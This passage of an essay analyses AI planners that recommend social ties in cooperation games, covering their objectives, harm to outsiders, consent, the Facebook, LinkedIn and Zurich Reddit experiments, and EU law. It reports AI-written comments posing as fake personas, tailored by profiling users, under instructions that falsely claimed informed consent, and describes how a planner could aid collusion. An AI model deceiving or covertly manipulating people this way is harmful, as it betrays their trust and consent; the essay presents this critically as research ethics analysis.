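But the planner has to count income in future rounds as well as the next one. As long as nobody changes their behaviour, every new tie that includes a cooperator adds to the total, so a planner that maximised only the next round's income would connect everyone. When McKee and colleagues tested such a planner, cooperation collapsed. Cutting a tie between a cooperator and a defector costs the group five cents a round, but if a defector with nine neighbours starts to cooperate, the group gains 45 cents a round. Eight such cuts would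 therefore raise the group's income if they led to one such change.

### What the 2023 planner was rewarded for

McKee and colleagues judged their planner mainly by the cooperation rate, but they trained it with a reward that combined the players' capital (their accumulated money) with the quality of its recommendations.

The capital part of the reward gives the planner a reason to create ties as well as increase cooperation, and several groups did end up with every possible tie. If the planner had been rewarded only for the cooperation rate, it might have learned to keep networks sparse, because people tend to cooperate less when they have more neighbours. The quality of recommendations is harder to defend as a goal in itself. Players benefit only from a suggestion's effects, so rewarding its quality probably makes more sense as an aid to training.

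In this experiment the measures mostly agreed. Groups with the trained planner had high capital and low inequality compared with the other groups, even though defectors earned more per round than cooperators. Inequality may have stayed low because people switched between cooperating and defecting, so the advantage did not always go to the same players.

Oin and colleagues rewarded their planner only for the average resources of 50 simulated players, and measured cooperation and inequality separately. On networks where a few players have many more ties than the rest, cooperation rose to nearly 100 per cent and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. But when the planner was trained on the same objective without help, cooperation averaged only 5 per cent across eight training runs. When the planner began by imitating simple hand-written rules, cooperation passed 90 per cent in seven out of eight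 runs.

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022) tests user engagement, an objective closer to those of commercial platforms. In its simulation, players copy successful neighbours and can replace ties they are unhappy with, and software recommends the new neighbours. Recommenders that maximised engagement generally, but not always, led to worse outcomes than recommenders aligned with users' interests.

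### Cooperation that harms outsiders

All these measures ignore people outside the network. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee are shopkeepers, and cooperating means not undercutting a neighbour's prices. The costs and benefits are the same as before, but each time one shopkeeper cooperates with another, customers lose eight cents. If everyone is connected, the shopkeepers gain 45 cents a round and their customers lose 72. If Dee is isolated, the shopkeepers gain 30 cents and the customers lose 48. A planner that maximises the shopkeepers' income would therefore choose the network that hurts customers most. It would also treat Dee as the problem, although she is the only shopkeeper competing on price.

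More generally, if each act of cooperation costs outsiders h, it is worth b − c − h to society as a whole. With the usual payoffs, cooperation does more harm than good once h exceeds five cents.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that collusion usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and that tacit collusion, unlike explicit collusion, happens without communication between the parties. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) examines how methods for preventing collusion among people could apply to AI agents. Both are mainly about AI systems that collude with each other, whereas a tie planner could help people collude. The shopkeepers would not need to discuss prices if software identified those who kept prices high and connected them.

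Cooperation can harm outsiders even when it is open and legal. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of a country that becomes more united and so poses a greater risk to its rivals. It asks what a social planner could do to encourage the right kinds of cooperation. A tie planner could start by measuring what happens to people outside the group, but its map of ties does not include them.

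### Ties that matter for other reasons

People often have reasons to keep a tie that have nothing to do with the game, such as friendship or news about jobs. Let v be what these are worth to each person per round. A cooperator loses 5 cents per round on a tie with a defector, so she benefits from cutting it only if v is below 5 cents. If she cuts it, the two people together lose 5 cents + 2v per round.

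Ties between two defectors show the problem most clearly. They are worth nothing in the game, and McKee and colleagues' planner suggested cutting them almost every time it could. But two coworkers who both neglect their team's shared chores may be close friends. Cutting their tie might lead them to do more of the chores, but it would also harm their friendship, which the planner does not measure.

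A tie can also matter much more to one person than to the other. In the job example from Dwork and colleagues' model, an unprivileged person gained 27 times as much from a privileged contact as the contact gained in return. A planner that uses only data on who just cooperated can't account for such differences.

McKee and colleagues treat people's decisions to accept or refuse a suggestion as evidence of their preferences. This helps, because someone who values a friendship can refuse to end it. But if the software asks only one of the two people, her answer isn't evidence of what the friendship is worth to the other.

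### When cooperators carry defectors

In the most equal of the three networks, Ana earns the least because she alone pays for Dee. The planner could spread this cost by moving Dee's tie from Ana to Ben, then to Cal, then back to Ana. Ana, Ben and Cal would then each earn about eight cents a round on average, and Dee would still earn ten.

McKee and colleagues' counts imply that a group under their planner had about 27 ties between cooperators and defectors at a time. These ties cost the average cooperator about 11 cents a round, compared with average earnings of about 40 cents.

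Keeping a cooperator tied to a defector can still be worthwhile if it leads the defector to cooperate later. With the usual payoffs, a cooperator breaks even on a neighbour who cooperates half the time, so the planner might keep her tie to an occasional defector for her own benefit. Asking her to support someone who almost never cooperates is harder to justify, even if it makes the group richer.

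### Cooperating to get better ties

If people learn that the planner gives more ties to cooperators, they may cooperate just long enough to get them. Suppose Lee has nine neighbours and usually defects. Cooperating for one round costs him 45 cents. If the planner then gives him three more cooperating neighbours and he goes back to defecting, each new neighbour earns him 10 cents a round until the tie ends. If the new ties last two rounds on average, he earns 60 cents from them, for a net gain of 15 cents.

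In general, for someone with k neighbours who gains g cooperating neighbours for L rounds, this trick pays if

g × L > k × c/b

With the usual payoffs, the right-hand side is half the number of neighbours Lee already has. Someone with no neighbours can therefore earn a good reputation for free. A planner whose only input is who cooperated in the last round cannot distinguish a player who gave nothing from one who gave 60 cents.

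The choices of McKee and colleagues' simulated players did not depend on their future earnings, so training would not have prepared the planner for this. Nobody appears to have tested whether people would do it once they understood how a tie planner worked.

Cooperating for selfish reasons is not necessarily a problem, since Lee's neighbours receive the same ten cents whatever his motive. Koster and colleagues point out that allocating money in proportion to what people return gives even self-interested players a reason to contribute. It becomes a problem when people cooperate while it costs them little and defect once they have many neighbours. A planner could prevent some of this by considering how much each person has given over many rounds, but it would have to keep records on individuals, which would reduce their privacy.

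### Total income and the worst-off person

The main objection to maximising total income is that it ignores who gets the money. In the fully connected network, Dee's 30 cents make up for what Ana, Ben and Cal lose, even though those three do all the work.

This objection is stronger when people differ in how much they can offer. Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023), in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, put 336 people in groups of eight and gave some of them more money, or made their contributions more valuable. Choosing partners and cooperating can then increase inequality. Suppose Ben's help is worth 20 cents to each neighbour and Cal's is worth eight, while both pay five. Each of Ben's ties adds 15 cents to the group's income and each of Cal's adds three. A planner that can make only a few suggestions would concentrate on Ben, and Cal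 could end up with few ties even if he always cooperates.

The planner could instead maximise the income of the worst-off person. This rules out isolating Dee, who would earn nothing. The lowest income in both of the other networks is five cents, but connecting Dee only to Ana is better for the second-worst-off person. The objection is that Dee would earn nothing because she defects. Helping her takes money from someone who cooperates, and if the planner always helps defectors, they have less reason to change. A planner with this goal would also reject a large gain for fifteen people if it cost the worst-off person a cent.

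Sometimes, though, people need help before they can cooperate. In Oin and colleagues' simulations, players can cooperate only if they have enough resources to pay into their own pool and each neighbour's. When each pool paid people in proportion to their contributions, defectors received nothing and could become too poor to cooperate again. Cooperation stalled at about 50 per cent, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. For uneven networks, Oin and colleagues therefore recommend protecting people with few ties from poverty, rewarding contributions from those with a moderate number, and redistributing money away from the best-connected.

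Equality alone is a poor target. In Oin and colleagues' study, cooperation and resources fell to almost zero when the pools gave everyone an equal share. The Gini coefficient also fell close to zero on three types of network, because everyone was equally poor, but it was close to 1 on the fourth, because a few players had the little that was left.

*Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* applies a worst-off objective to artificial agents. People might react differently, especially if they think the weakest member isn't trying.

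### When players prefer the rule that earns less

Koster and colleagues' allocation study offers some evidence on how people react to different objectives. The simple rule that they derived from their trained planner mixes two ways of sharing a pool of R units, which can hold up to 200. The weight on equal shares is

w = (R/200)²²

and the rest of the pool goes to players in proportion to what they returned in the last round. This weight falls sharply as the pool shrinks. Someone who returned nothing would receive 50 units from a full pool, about 15 if it held 190, about four if it held 180, and practically nothing if it held 100.

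Players earned more in total under the retrained planner than under this rule, so the planner did better on the objective the researchers had chosen, but players still preferred the rule.

This does not prove that people prefer simple rules to neural networks, because the researchers explained the rule to players but deliberately told them only the goal of the trained planner. Players may have liked the explanation, the greater equality or the rule itself. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same amount of information, for example by telling each group only the goal.

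### Letting participants vote

If players care about more than total income, researchers could train a planner to do what the players vote for. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, did this with a game about sharing money. In each round, four players received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a planner divided it. One player received ten coins a round and the other three between two and ten each.

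They compared their planner with three familiar ways of dividing the fund. Suppose the richest player contributes five of ten coins, and the others each contribute both of their two coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the payouts are:

| Rule | Basis for the payout | Richest player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
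| Liberal egalitarian | Share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers trained the planner on simulated players that imitated human play. These players were more likely to vote for a method that paid them more relative to their starting coins. Real people then played ten rounds under the planner and ten under one of the other rules, and voted on which to use for a final paid game. The planner won 66.2 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. It had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule when starting incomes were most unequal.

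The planner mostly paid people according to the share of their coins they contributed, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. A planner that rewires social ties might therefore treat defectors more harshly than McKee and colleagues' planner did if it were trained on votes.

Votes can favour a majority at the expense of a minority, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge. In the four-person network, Ana, Ben and Cal would outvote Dee and isolate her rather than connect everyone. If Ana were the only cooperator, the three defectors could vote to connect her to all of them. She would lose 15 cents a round, and each of them would gain 10 cents.

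The voting study suggests that a minority has some protection if the majority needs its cooperation. The researchers trained another planner on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When incomes were unequal, this planner gave most of the money to the three poorer players, who could outvote the richest one. But the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2 per cent of participants voted for the original planner. Ana could protect herself in the same way by refusing to cooperate, but Dee cannot, because the others lose nothing by excluding her. Customers harmed by the shopkeepers' cooperation have no vote.

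### Limits set by individual claims

Koster and colleagues suggest changing the planner's objective to protect minorities, as laws often do. One way to do this is to subtract a penalty for inequality from total income. Suppose the penalty is λ times the gap between the highest and lowest earner. The three networks then score:

- Dee isolated: 0.30 − 0.10λ
- Dee tied to Ana only: 0.35 − 0.05λ
- everyone connected: 0.45 − 0.25λ

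The planner would connect everyone if λ is below 0.5 and would connect Dee only to Ana if it is above. Nothing in the game determines which value of λ is right. With any fixed penalty, a large enough gain for some people can outweigh the harm to others.

A stricter approach gives individuals claims that the planner must respect however much the group would gain by ignoring them. The planner would maximise total income only among the networks that satisfy these claims. Suppose everyone has a claim to earn at least five cents, and cooperators have a claim not to fall more than five cents behind any defector. The first claim rules out isolating Dee and the second rules out connecting everyone, which leaves the network where Dee is tied only to Ana. Other claims could protect friendships that both people want to keep, or limit the harm to outsiders.

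Engineers already have methods for training planners under such limits. Oin and colleagues note that constrained reinforcement learning can build safety or distributional requirements into training. No published experiment appears to have applied this method to a planner that recommends ties to people.

The main difficulty is deciding which claims should count, because they can conflict. In the four-person group, no network can give everyone more than five cents. Dee earns nothing unless she has a tie with a cooperator, and a cooperator tied to Dee can earn at most five cents. Someone therefore has to decide whether Dee's claim to a higher income outweighs Ana's claim not to pay for it.

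Outside money can ease this conflict. If Dee's only neighbour were a bot that always cooperated, like the bots in Shirado and Christakis's experiment, all four people would earn ten cents each and no cooperator would have to support her. She would still have a reason to start cooperating, because if she did and the others accepted her, she would earn 20 cents and they would earn 15 each.

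## Consent and the right to steer other people's ties

A person's claims limit what a planner may do to them, but people can usually waive their own claims. If Ana agrees to support Dee for a while, it is hard to argue that the planner has wronged Ana. Whether a planner wrongs the people in a network therefore depends largely on whether they have agreed to what it does, and on what counts as agreeing.

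### Why accepting a suggestion might be enough

McKee and colleagues treat people's answers to suggestions as a "revealed preference", or evidence of what they want. One could go further and argue that a planner needs no other consent.

Several facts support this argument. A player can refuse a suggestion without penalty and keep the ties she already had. She can also draw on information the software doesn't have, such as an old friendship. The participants knew the rules, because they gave informed consent, played a tutorial round and passed a test before the game began. By contrast, players in Koster and colleagues' allocation study had to take whatever the planner gave them.

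People often influence each other's ties without permission. If Ben tells Kim that Lee never does his share, and Kim stops working with Lee, few of us would say that Ben needed Lee's consent. A program that shows Kim the same fact and lets her decide what to do seems no worse, and it may be more accurate than gossip.

McKee and colleagues write that using such planners in practice would raise further questions about consent and governance.

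### What a single decision leaves out

A choice shows what someone prefers among the options on offer, and the planner picks the options. A full group of sixteen has 120 possible pairs, and the trained planner made about 35 suggestions a round, so players could not change the other 85 or so pairs in that round. When Kim accepts a tie with Ben, we learn that she prefers it to having no tie with him. She might have preferred a tie with Cal, but the planner didn't suggest one.

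Defaults can matter even more. Suppose 100 people each receive a suggestion to change one tie, and 20 accept, 20 refuse and 60 never respond. Software that requires acceptance changes 20 ties, whereas software that acts unless someone refuses changes 80, even though people's preferences are the same. Ranking on platforms has a similar effect, because a user who sees three suggested accounts may never hear of the fourth.

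People also see one suggestion at a time, while the planner's effects come from all the suggestions combined. Suppose Lee has six cooperating neighbours who decide independently. If each has a 10 per cent chance of dropping him in the next round, the chance that all six do is one in a million. If the software advises all six to drop him and each has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, that chance rises to 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. Each neighbour freely decides about her own tie without choosing to isolate Lee or knowing that he is being isolated.

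Nobody asks for Lee's consent. Kim may drop him for any reason, so his complaint is against whoever runs the software. Similarly, an employer may turn down an applicant, but most people would object to someone who sent a blacklist to every employer in town, even if each employer could ignore it. Lee's complaint is weaker if he can regain his neighbours quickly, or if the software also suggests ties that benefit him, as the trained planner did early in the game.

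Refusing may also be harder outside the laboratory. If a manager introduces the planner and can see who rejects its suggestions, an employee might agree to stop working with a colleague because refusing would look uncooperative. In that case, we could not treat her agreement as evidence of what she wants.

### Disclosure and explanation

Suggestions to cut ties still worked when Shirado and Christakis told players about the bots, so a planner may not need secrecy. But people can easily miss a disclosure. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German experiment in which only about 42 per cent of those who read a short nutrition text labelled as AI-generated reported any mention of a source. The label barely affected how people rated the text, possibly because most overlooked it.

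The operator of a planner could check for this problem by asking users, a week after the notice, whether software suggests their contacts and what the suggestions are meant to achieve. If most don't know, the notice has not informed them.

A general notice also leaves out much of what people would want to know. In early rounds, the trained planner often suggested ties between cooperators and defectors, which cost the cooperator five cents a round. An honest explanation to Kim would be that Lee defected in the last round, that the tie will cost her money if he defects again, and that the planner suggests it because cooperative neighbours may change his behaviour. If Kim would accept the suggestion without this explanation but refuse it with the explanation, her acceptance wasn't informed. Researchers could measure how often this happens by giving the explanation to a random half of the players.

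Such explanations are feasible because McKee and colleagues' short table of probabilities worked about as well as their neural network. The main drawbacks are that people who know the rule can exploit it, and that explaining a suggestion to Kim draws her attention to Lee's behaviour.

### Asking both people

Asking both people before changing their tie seems like an obvious way to address Lee's complaint. The table shows what would happen if people cared only about what they earn from the tie itself.

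| Pair | Value of the tie per round | Would both agree to make it? | Would both agree to cut it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 5 cents to each | Yes | No |
| Cooperator and defector | −5 cents to the cooperator, 10 to the defector | No, the cooperator would refuse | No, the defector would refuse |
| Two defectors | Nothing to either | Neither would mind | Neither would mind |

Requiring both people to agree to a new tie would protect cooperators from neighbours they don't want. But if ending a tie also required both to agree, Lee could keep Kim paying for him as long as he liked. People don't normally need a friend's permission to end a friendship, and a planner should not introduce such a rule. It makes more sense to require both people's consent to form a tie but let either of them end it, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

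That would still let the software advise all six of Lee's neighbours to drop him at once, so it needs a separate limit. It could advise no more than one neighbour to drop him in each round, tell him when it does so, and let him dispute the record of his behaviour. He would then lose all six neighbours through its advice only if it advised against him in six separate rounds, which gives him time to respond. Nobody appears to have tested whether a planner with this limit would still increase cooperation.

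### A real way to opt out

McKee and colleagues suggest that future systems could include an "exit option" that lets people stop dealing with the planner altogether. An exit that only stops Lee from receiving suggestions is easy to provide, but the planner can still recommend that other people drop him. A fuller exit would also stop the planner from making suggestions about him.

Opting out can itself suggest that a person defects. Suppose a group contains 12 cooperators and four defectors. All four defectors opt out, and so does one cooperator who values her privacy. Anyone who sees that a person has opted out can infer an 80 per cent chance that this person defects. The cooperator then has a reason to opt back in, which would leave only defectors outside. The software could make this inference less reliable by also leaving out some people at random. If it left out four of the other 11 cooperators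 in each round, the chance that a person left out defects would fall to four in nine, or 44 per cent.

The option to leave the system is also of little use if it means leaving a job or losing hundreds of contacts. People who leave should be able to keep their existing ties and find new ones on their own, which participants in McKee and colleagues' study could not do.

Because one person's choice to take part affects her contacts, people might also want to decide together. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) cites work by Lovato and colleagues (2022) on "distributed consent", which lets people make their consent depend on their contacts' consent. Kim might agree to a planner only if at least half of her contacts do. This could give groups more bargaining power. But if everyone waits for half of their contacts to agree, nobody will agree, even if they would all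 be happy to take part together.

### Facebook's experiment with emotions

In January 2012, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two Cornell University researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week. The software hid some of their friends' posts, choosing from those with positive words for some users and those with negative words for others. Each of these posts had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Comparison groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. Users kept all their ties and could still find the hidden posts on their friends' own pages, but some friends had less chance to influence them.

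When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points. Posts averaged about 40 words, so this is one fewer positive word in every 25 posts.

Nobody told the users they were in an experiment. The 2014 paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project fell outside its human research protection programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* reports two main objections, that users had consented only to the standard terms and that no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the ethics.

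In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, noted that a private company had no obligation to follow the US rules on human research. But Verma was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that Facebook and the lead author apologised, and that the backlash surprised the company, the researchers and the journal.

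The effect's tiny size is a weak defence, because the researchers ran the experiment to find out whether emotions spread this way and could not have been sure beforehand that the effect would be small.

### LinkedIn's experiments with ties

LinkedIn's experiments, published in 2022, changed which ties people formed and so affected their chances of getting a job. UPI (2022) reported that the company did not notify its users. The ethics board at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had approved the study.

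In The Hastings Center's *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent*, the bioethicist Craig Klugman calculated that LinkedIn members would have to read 46 pages of agreements and policies to learn that the company could experiment on them. Nobody debriefed them afterwards, and those who disagreed with the terms could only close their accounts. According to ACS's *Secret study conducted on 20 million LinkedIn users*, LinkedIn replied that it had used "non-invasive" techniques "without any experimentation on members". That denial is hard to reconcile with randomly assigning millions of members to different recommendations.

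LinkedIn has a better defence. It has to recommend someone, and it could have given every member either version without attracting much attention. Nobody knew beforehand which version would help more people find work, and a random comparison was the only way to find out.

This justifies comparing the versions, but it doesn't justify keeping members uninformed. LinkedIn could have told them in plain language that it tests different recommendations, and let anyone who objected keep the standard version. Members would not have needed to know which version they were seeing, so telling them about the tests need not have spoiled the experiment.

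### The undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich deceived people much more directly, by posting AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, and The Decoder reports 1,783 AI-written comments.

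The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to a post by the forum's moderators quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A second AI system guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts so that the comments could be tailored to them. The instructions for this system, reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, included the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

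The researchers did not tell the users, the moderators or Reddit about the experiment until it was over. A university ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments.

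The moderators complained to the university, which they said gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish their results. The university had at first defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university later said the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that responsibility lay with the researchers.

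Researchers can study covert persuasion without hiding the whole study. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants agreed to take part after learning that they might encounter persuasive information. A chatbot then covertly argued against their political views for eight weeks, with little effect. People who sign up for a study may react differently from forum users who suspect nothing, so some questions would be harder to answer with consent.

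A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article drew on the ethicist Sissela Bok to suggest a similar approach for whole communities. The researchers could have asked members whether they would accept deceptive posts for research in general, without revealing the details. The reader expected the members to refuse, but argued that the researchers should have asked anyway.

Secret experiments can also harm people who never take part in them. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses the Zurich comments, argues that traditional research ethics focuses on individual consent and may miss harm to a community. If members can no longer tell whether they are talking to a person, everyone on the forum is worse off. People who discovered that a secret planner had arranged some of their friendships might likewise begin to doubt their other friendships.

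*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes an experiment run without consent, in which accounts gave awards to Reddit users and stated this purpose in their profiles. The researchers planned to explain the experiment in a public post when they published the study. An unexpected award is a small intrusion, but losing a friend or a working relationship can be a serious harm, so the case for asking first is much stronger for a tie planner.

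### Power over who meets whom

Even if everyone consented to every suggestion, someone would still have to decide what the planner is for. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. A tie planner can do all three by reducing Lee's income, offering Kim a new neighbour and, over time, changing how the group regards people who defect.

Lazar distinguishes between power that limits a relationship from outside and power that operates within it. Law is the first kind, and a person can break it and risk the penalty. Software through which people deal with each other is the second kind. They can do only what the software allows, and can refuse only if its designers let them. McKee and colleagues gave people a way to refuse, but another designer could remove that option.

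Matchmakers and brokers have always had the power to steer other people's ties. They adapt to the people they deal with, but each reaches only a few. Laws and languages affect almost everyone but change slowly, and no single person controls a language. Lazar argues that algorithmic systems combine the reach of laws and languages with a matchmaker's ability to adapt, and that one person can change these systems for billions of people.

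Lazar gives three reasons to be suspicious of such power, each of which applies to a planner:

- **Individual liberty:** whoever controls the planner could retrain it to isolate critics instead of defectors, even if the current version is harmless.
- **Relational equality:** the operator can rearrange the members' relationships, but they have no similar power over the operator.
- **Collective self-determination:** the group takes a shape that reflects a goal its members may not have chosen.

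Lazar thinks power can overcome these objections if it is used for justified ends, through legitimate procedures, and by those with proper authority. The right to refuse a suggestion helps with the first objection but does little about the other two.

### Fair treatment when people disagree

According to *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023), the philosopher Iason Gabriel divides alignment into the technical problem of how to build values into a system and the normative problem of which values to choose. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel argues that to solve the normative problem, we need principles that treat people fairly and that they can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, but we don't need to discover the one true morality.

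One method he considers is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. In the four-person example, suppose each person has an equal chance of being Ana, Ben, Cal or Dee. Connecting everyone gives the highest expected income, 11.25 cents a round, but also a three in four chance of earning only five cents. If only Ana has a tie with Dee, the expected income is 8.75 cents, with a three in four chance of earning ten. A cautious person might well prefer the second arrangement.

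One objection is that Dee chooses to defect, so it may be wrong to treat her position as a matter of luck. The method works better for differences that people don't control, such as how much their help is worth to others.

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed the idea of fairness further in *A matter of principle? AI alignment as the fair treatment of claims* (2025). They argue that an AI system's operation must be justifiable to the other people it affects, even if the system follows its user's intentions or is helpful, honest and harmless. They propose aligning AI with principles produced by fair processes.

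Gabriel and Keeling's view fits tie planners well, because software could carry out Kim's wishes perfectly and still treat Lee unfairly. On their view, Lee's claims count even though he isn't the user. Their approach does not by itself settle how much his claims should count against Kim's, and people may disagree about which process is fair.

### The argument that no network is neutral

A defender of planners can reply that something always shapes a network. Office layouts affect who talks at lunch, and teachers decide which children sit together. Doing nothing has consequences too, since cooperation fell in McKee and colleagues' groups when nobody could change their ties. Random suggestions on a platform aren't neutral either, because in Su and colleagues' model, following random links favours people who are already popular. The defender can then argue that if no arrangement is neutral,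 it makes sense to choose one that helps people cooperate.

This is a good answer to a platform that denies responsibility for the ties it recommends, but it does not establish who may choose the arrangement. Every town needs a street plan, but that does not entitle the person with the best design software to decide where the streets go.

Lazar's comparison with older structures also weakens the reply. Languages and customs mostly emerge from many people's uncoordinated choices, so it is hard to hold anyone responsible for them. A planner has an operator who can foresee some of its effects and change it, so the operator can owe people a justification that nobody owes them for a custom.

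The reply is most convincing where a recommender already exists. If LinkedIn began to favour helpful people, it would be putting its existing power to a new use. A planner for a town or a group of friends would create a new power, along with new records of how people behave. The people there could reasonably demand a stronger justification, and they could decide they don't want a planner at all.

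### Giving members control

McKee and colleagues argue that communities should be able to withdraw from, contribute to, steer or resist such systems. There are practical reasons for this, since members know which ties matter for reasons the software cannot detect, and they may notice harm before the operator does. A group also has some moral claim to choose its own goal, even if an expert would choose a better one.

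In a workplace of 200 people, for example, a panel of employees could choose and publish the planner's objective. The operator would report regularly on what happened to people who lost ties. The planner would stop after six months unless employees voted to renew it, so it could not continue by default. The majority would not be able to change some individual protections.

Well-connected people might still dominate the process. Under the trained planner, cooperators ended up with more neighbours than defectors and so had more chances to influence others. If a real group debated whether to keep such a planner, the people who had gained most from it would be best placed to persuade the rest. A secret ballot would only partly solve this. Choosing the panel by lot would give people with few ties the same chance of a seat as everyone else.

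Someone also has to speak for the community. The moderators of r/changemyview said they gladly help researchers who approach them beforehand, and the Zurich committee now intends to consult online communities before experiments. Moderators can consider rules and risks that individual users might miss, but members may disagree with the moderators. Outsiders, such as the customers of the shopkeepers who avoid undercutting one another, also need a representative.

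### European law

Two European Union laws in force in late 2026 cover parts of this problem. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to explain their recommender systems and forbids them to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

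These rules help the person who receives a recommendation, but they do much less for the person it concerns. If Lee chooses a feed without profiling, the platform may still be able to use his behaviour to advise Kim. The rules require platforms to explain their criteria, but not the overall network that their suggestions produce. They generally do not cover internal workplace software, because it does not spread information to the public.

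The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the main ban to apply, an AI system must meet all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
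3. It leads someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers harm to people other than the person manipulated, so it could protect Lee if deceptive suggestions led his colleagues to isolate him. But a planner that makes honest suggestions would not meet the first condition, however much harm it did. A deceptive planner might escape the ban if it harmed each person only slightly. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which could cover some university experiments.

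The Act's ban on social scoring may matter more for planners that keep long records. It covers systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A planner that used someone's record of unreturned favours to limit their contacts at work could fall under this ban, but one that used a player's choices only within the same game probably would not. Keeping longer records would make the planner harder to cheat, but could also make the ban more likely to apply.

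### What people are willing to accept

Nobody appears to have published a survey asking people whether they would accept software that advises others to keep or drop them. Public reactions to the three experiments are a poor substitute, because people who object are more likely to write in. One of the Facebook researchers received hundreds of worried emails, and the moderators' post about the Zurich experiment drew about 1,500 comments. These reactions show that some people cared a great deal, but not how many of those affected would have refused.

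Even so, the complaints weren't about research in general. The moderators of r/changemyview listed earlier studies in which the forum had taken part. They objected to the Zurich team because it had not asked permission and had manipulated members rather than only observing them.

A useful survey would describe the same planner to everyone but vary the respondent's role. Half the respondents would imagine receiving a suggestion to drop a colleague, and the other half would imagine being that colleague. The survey could also vary whether the colleague learns about the suggestion, and whether a manager or an elected panel sets the planner's goal. If people approve of the planner mainly when they imagine receiving its advice, a high approval rating would be weak evidence of consent from the people it suggests dropping.

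People may also answer differently once they have experienced a planner. Researchers could let groups play with and without one and then vote on which version to use in a final paid game, as Koster and colleagues did with ways of sharing money. They should report the votes of players who lost ties separately, because a large majority could approve of a planner even if nearly everyone it had isolated opposed it.
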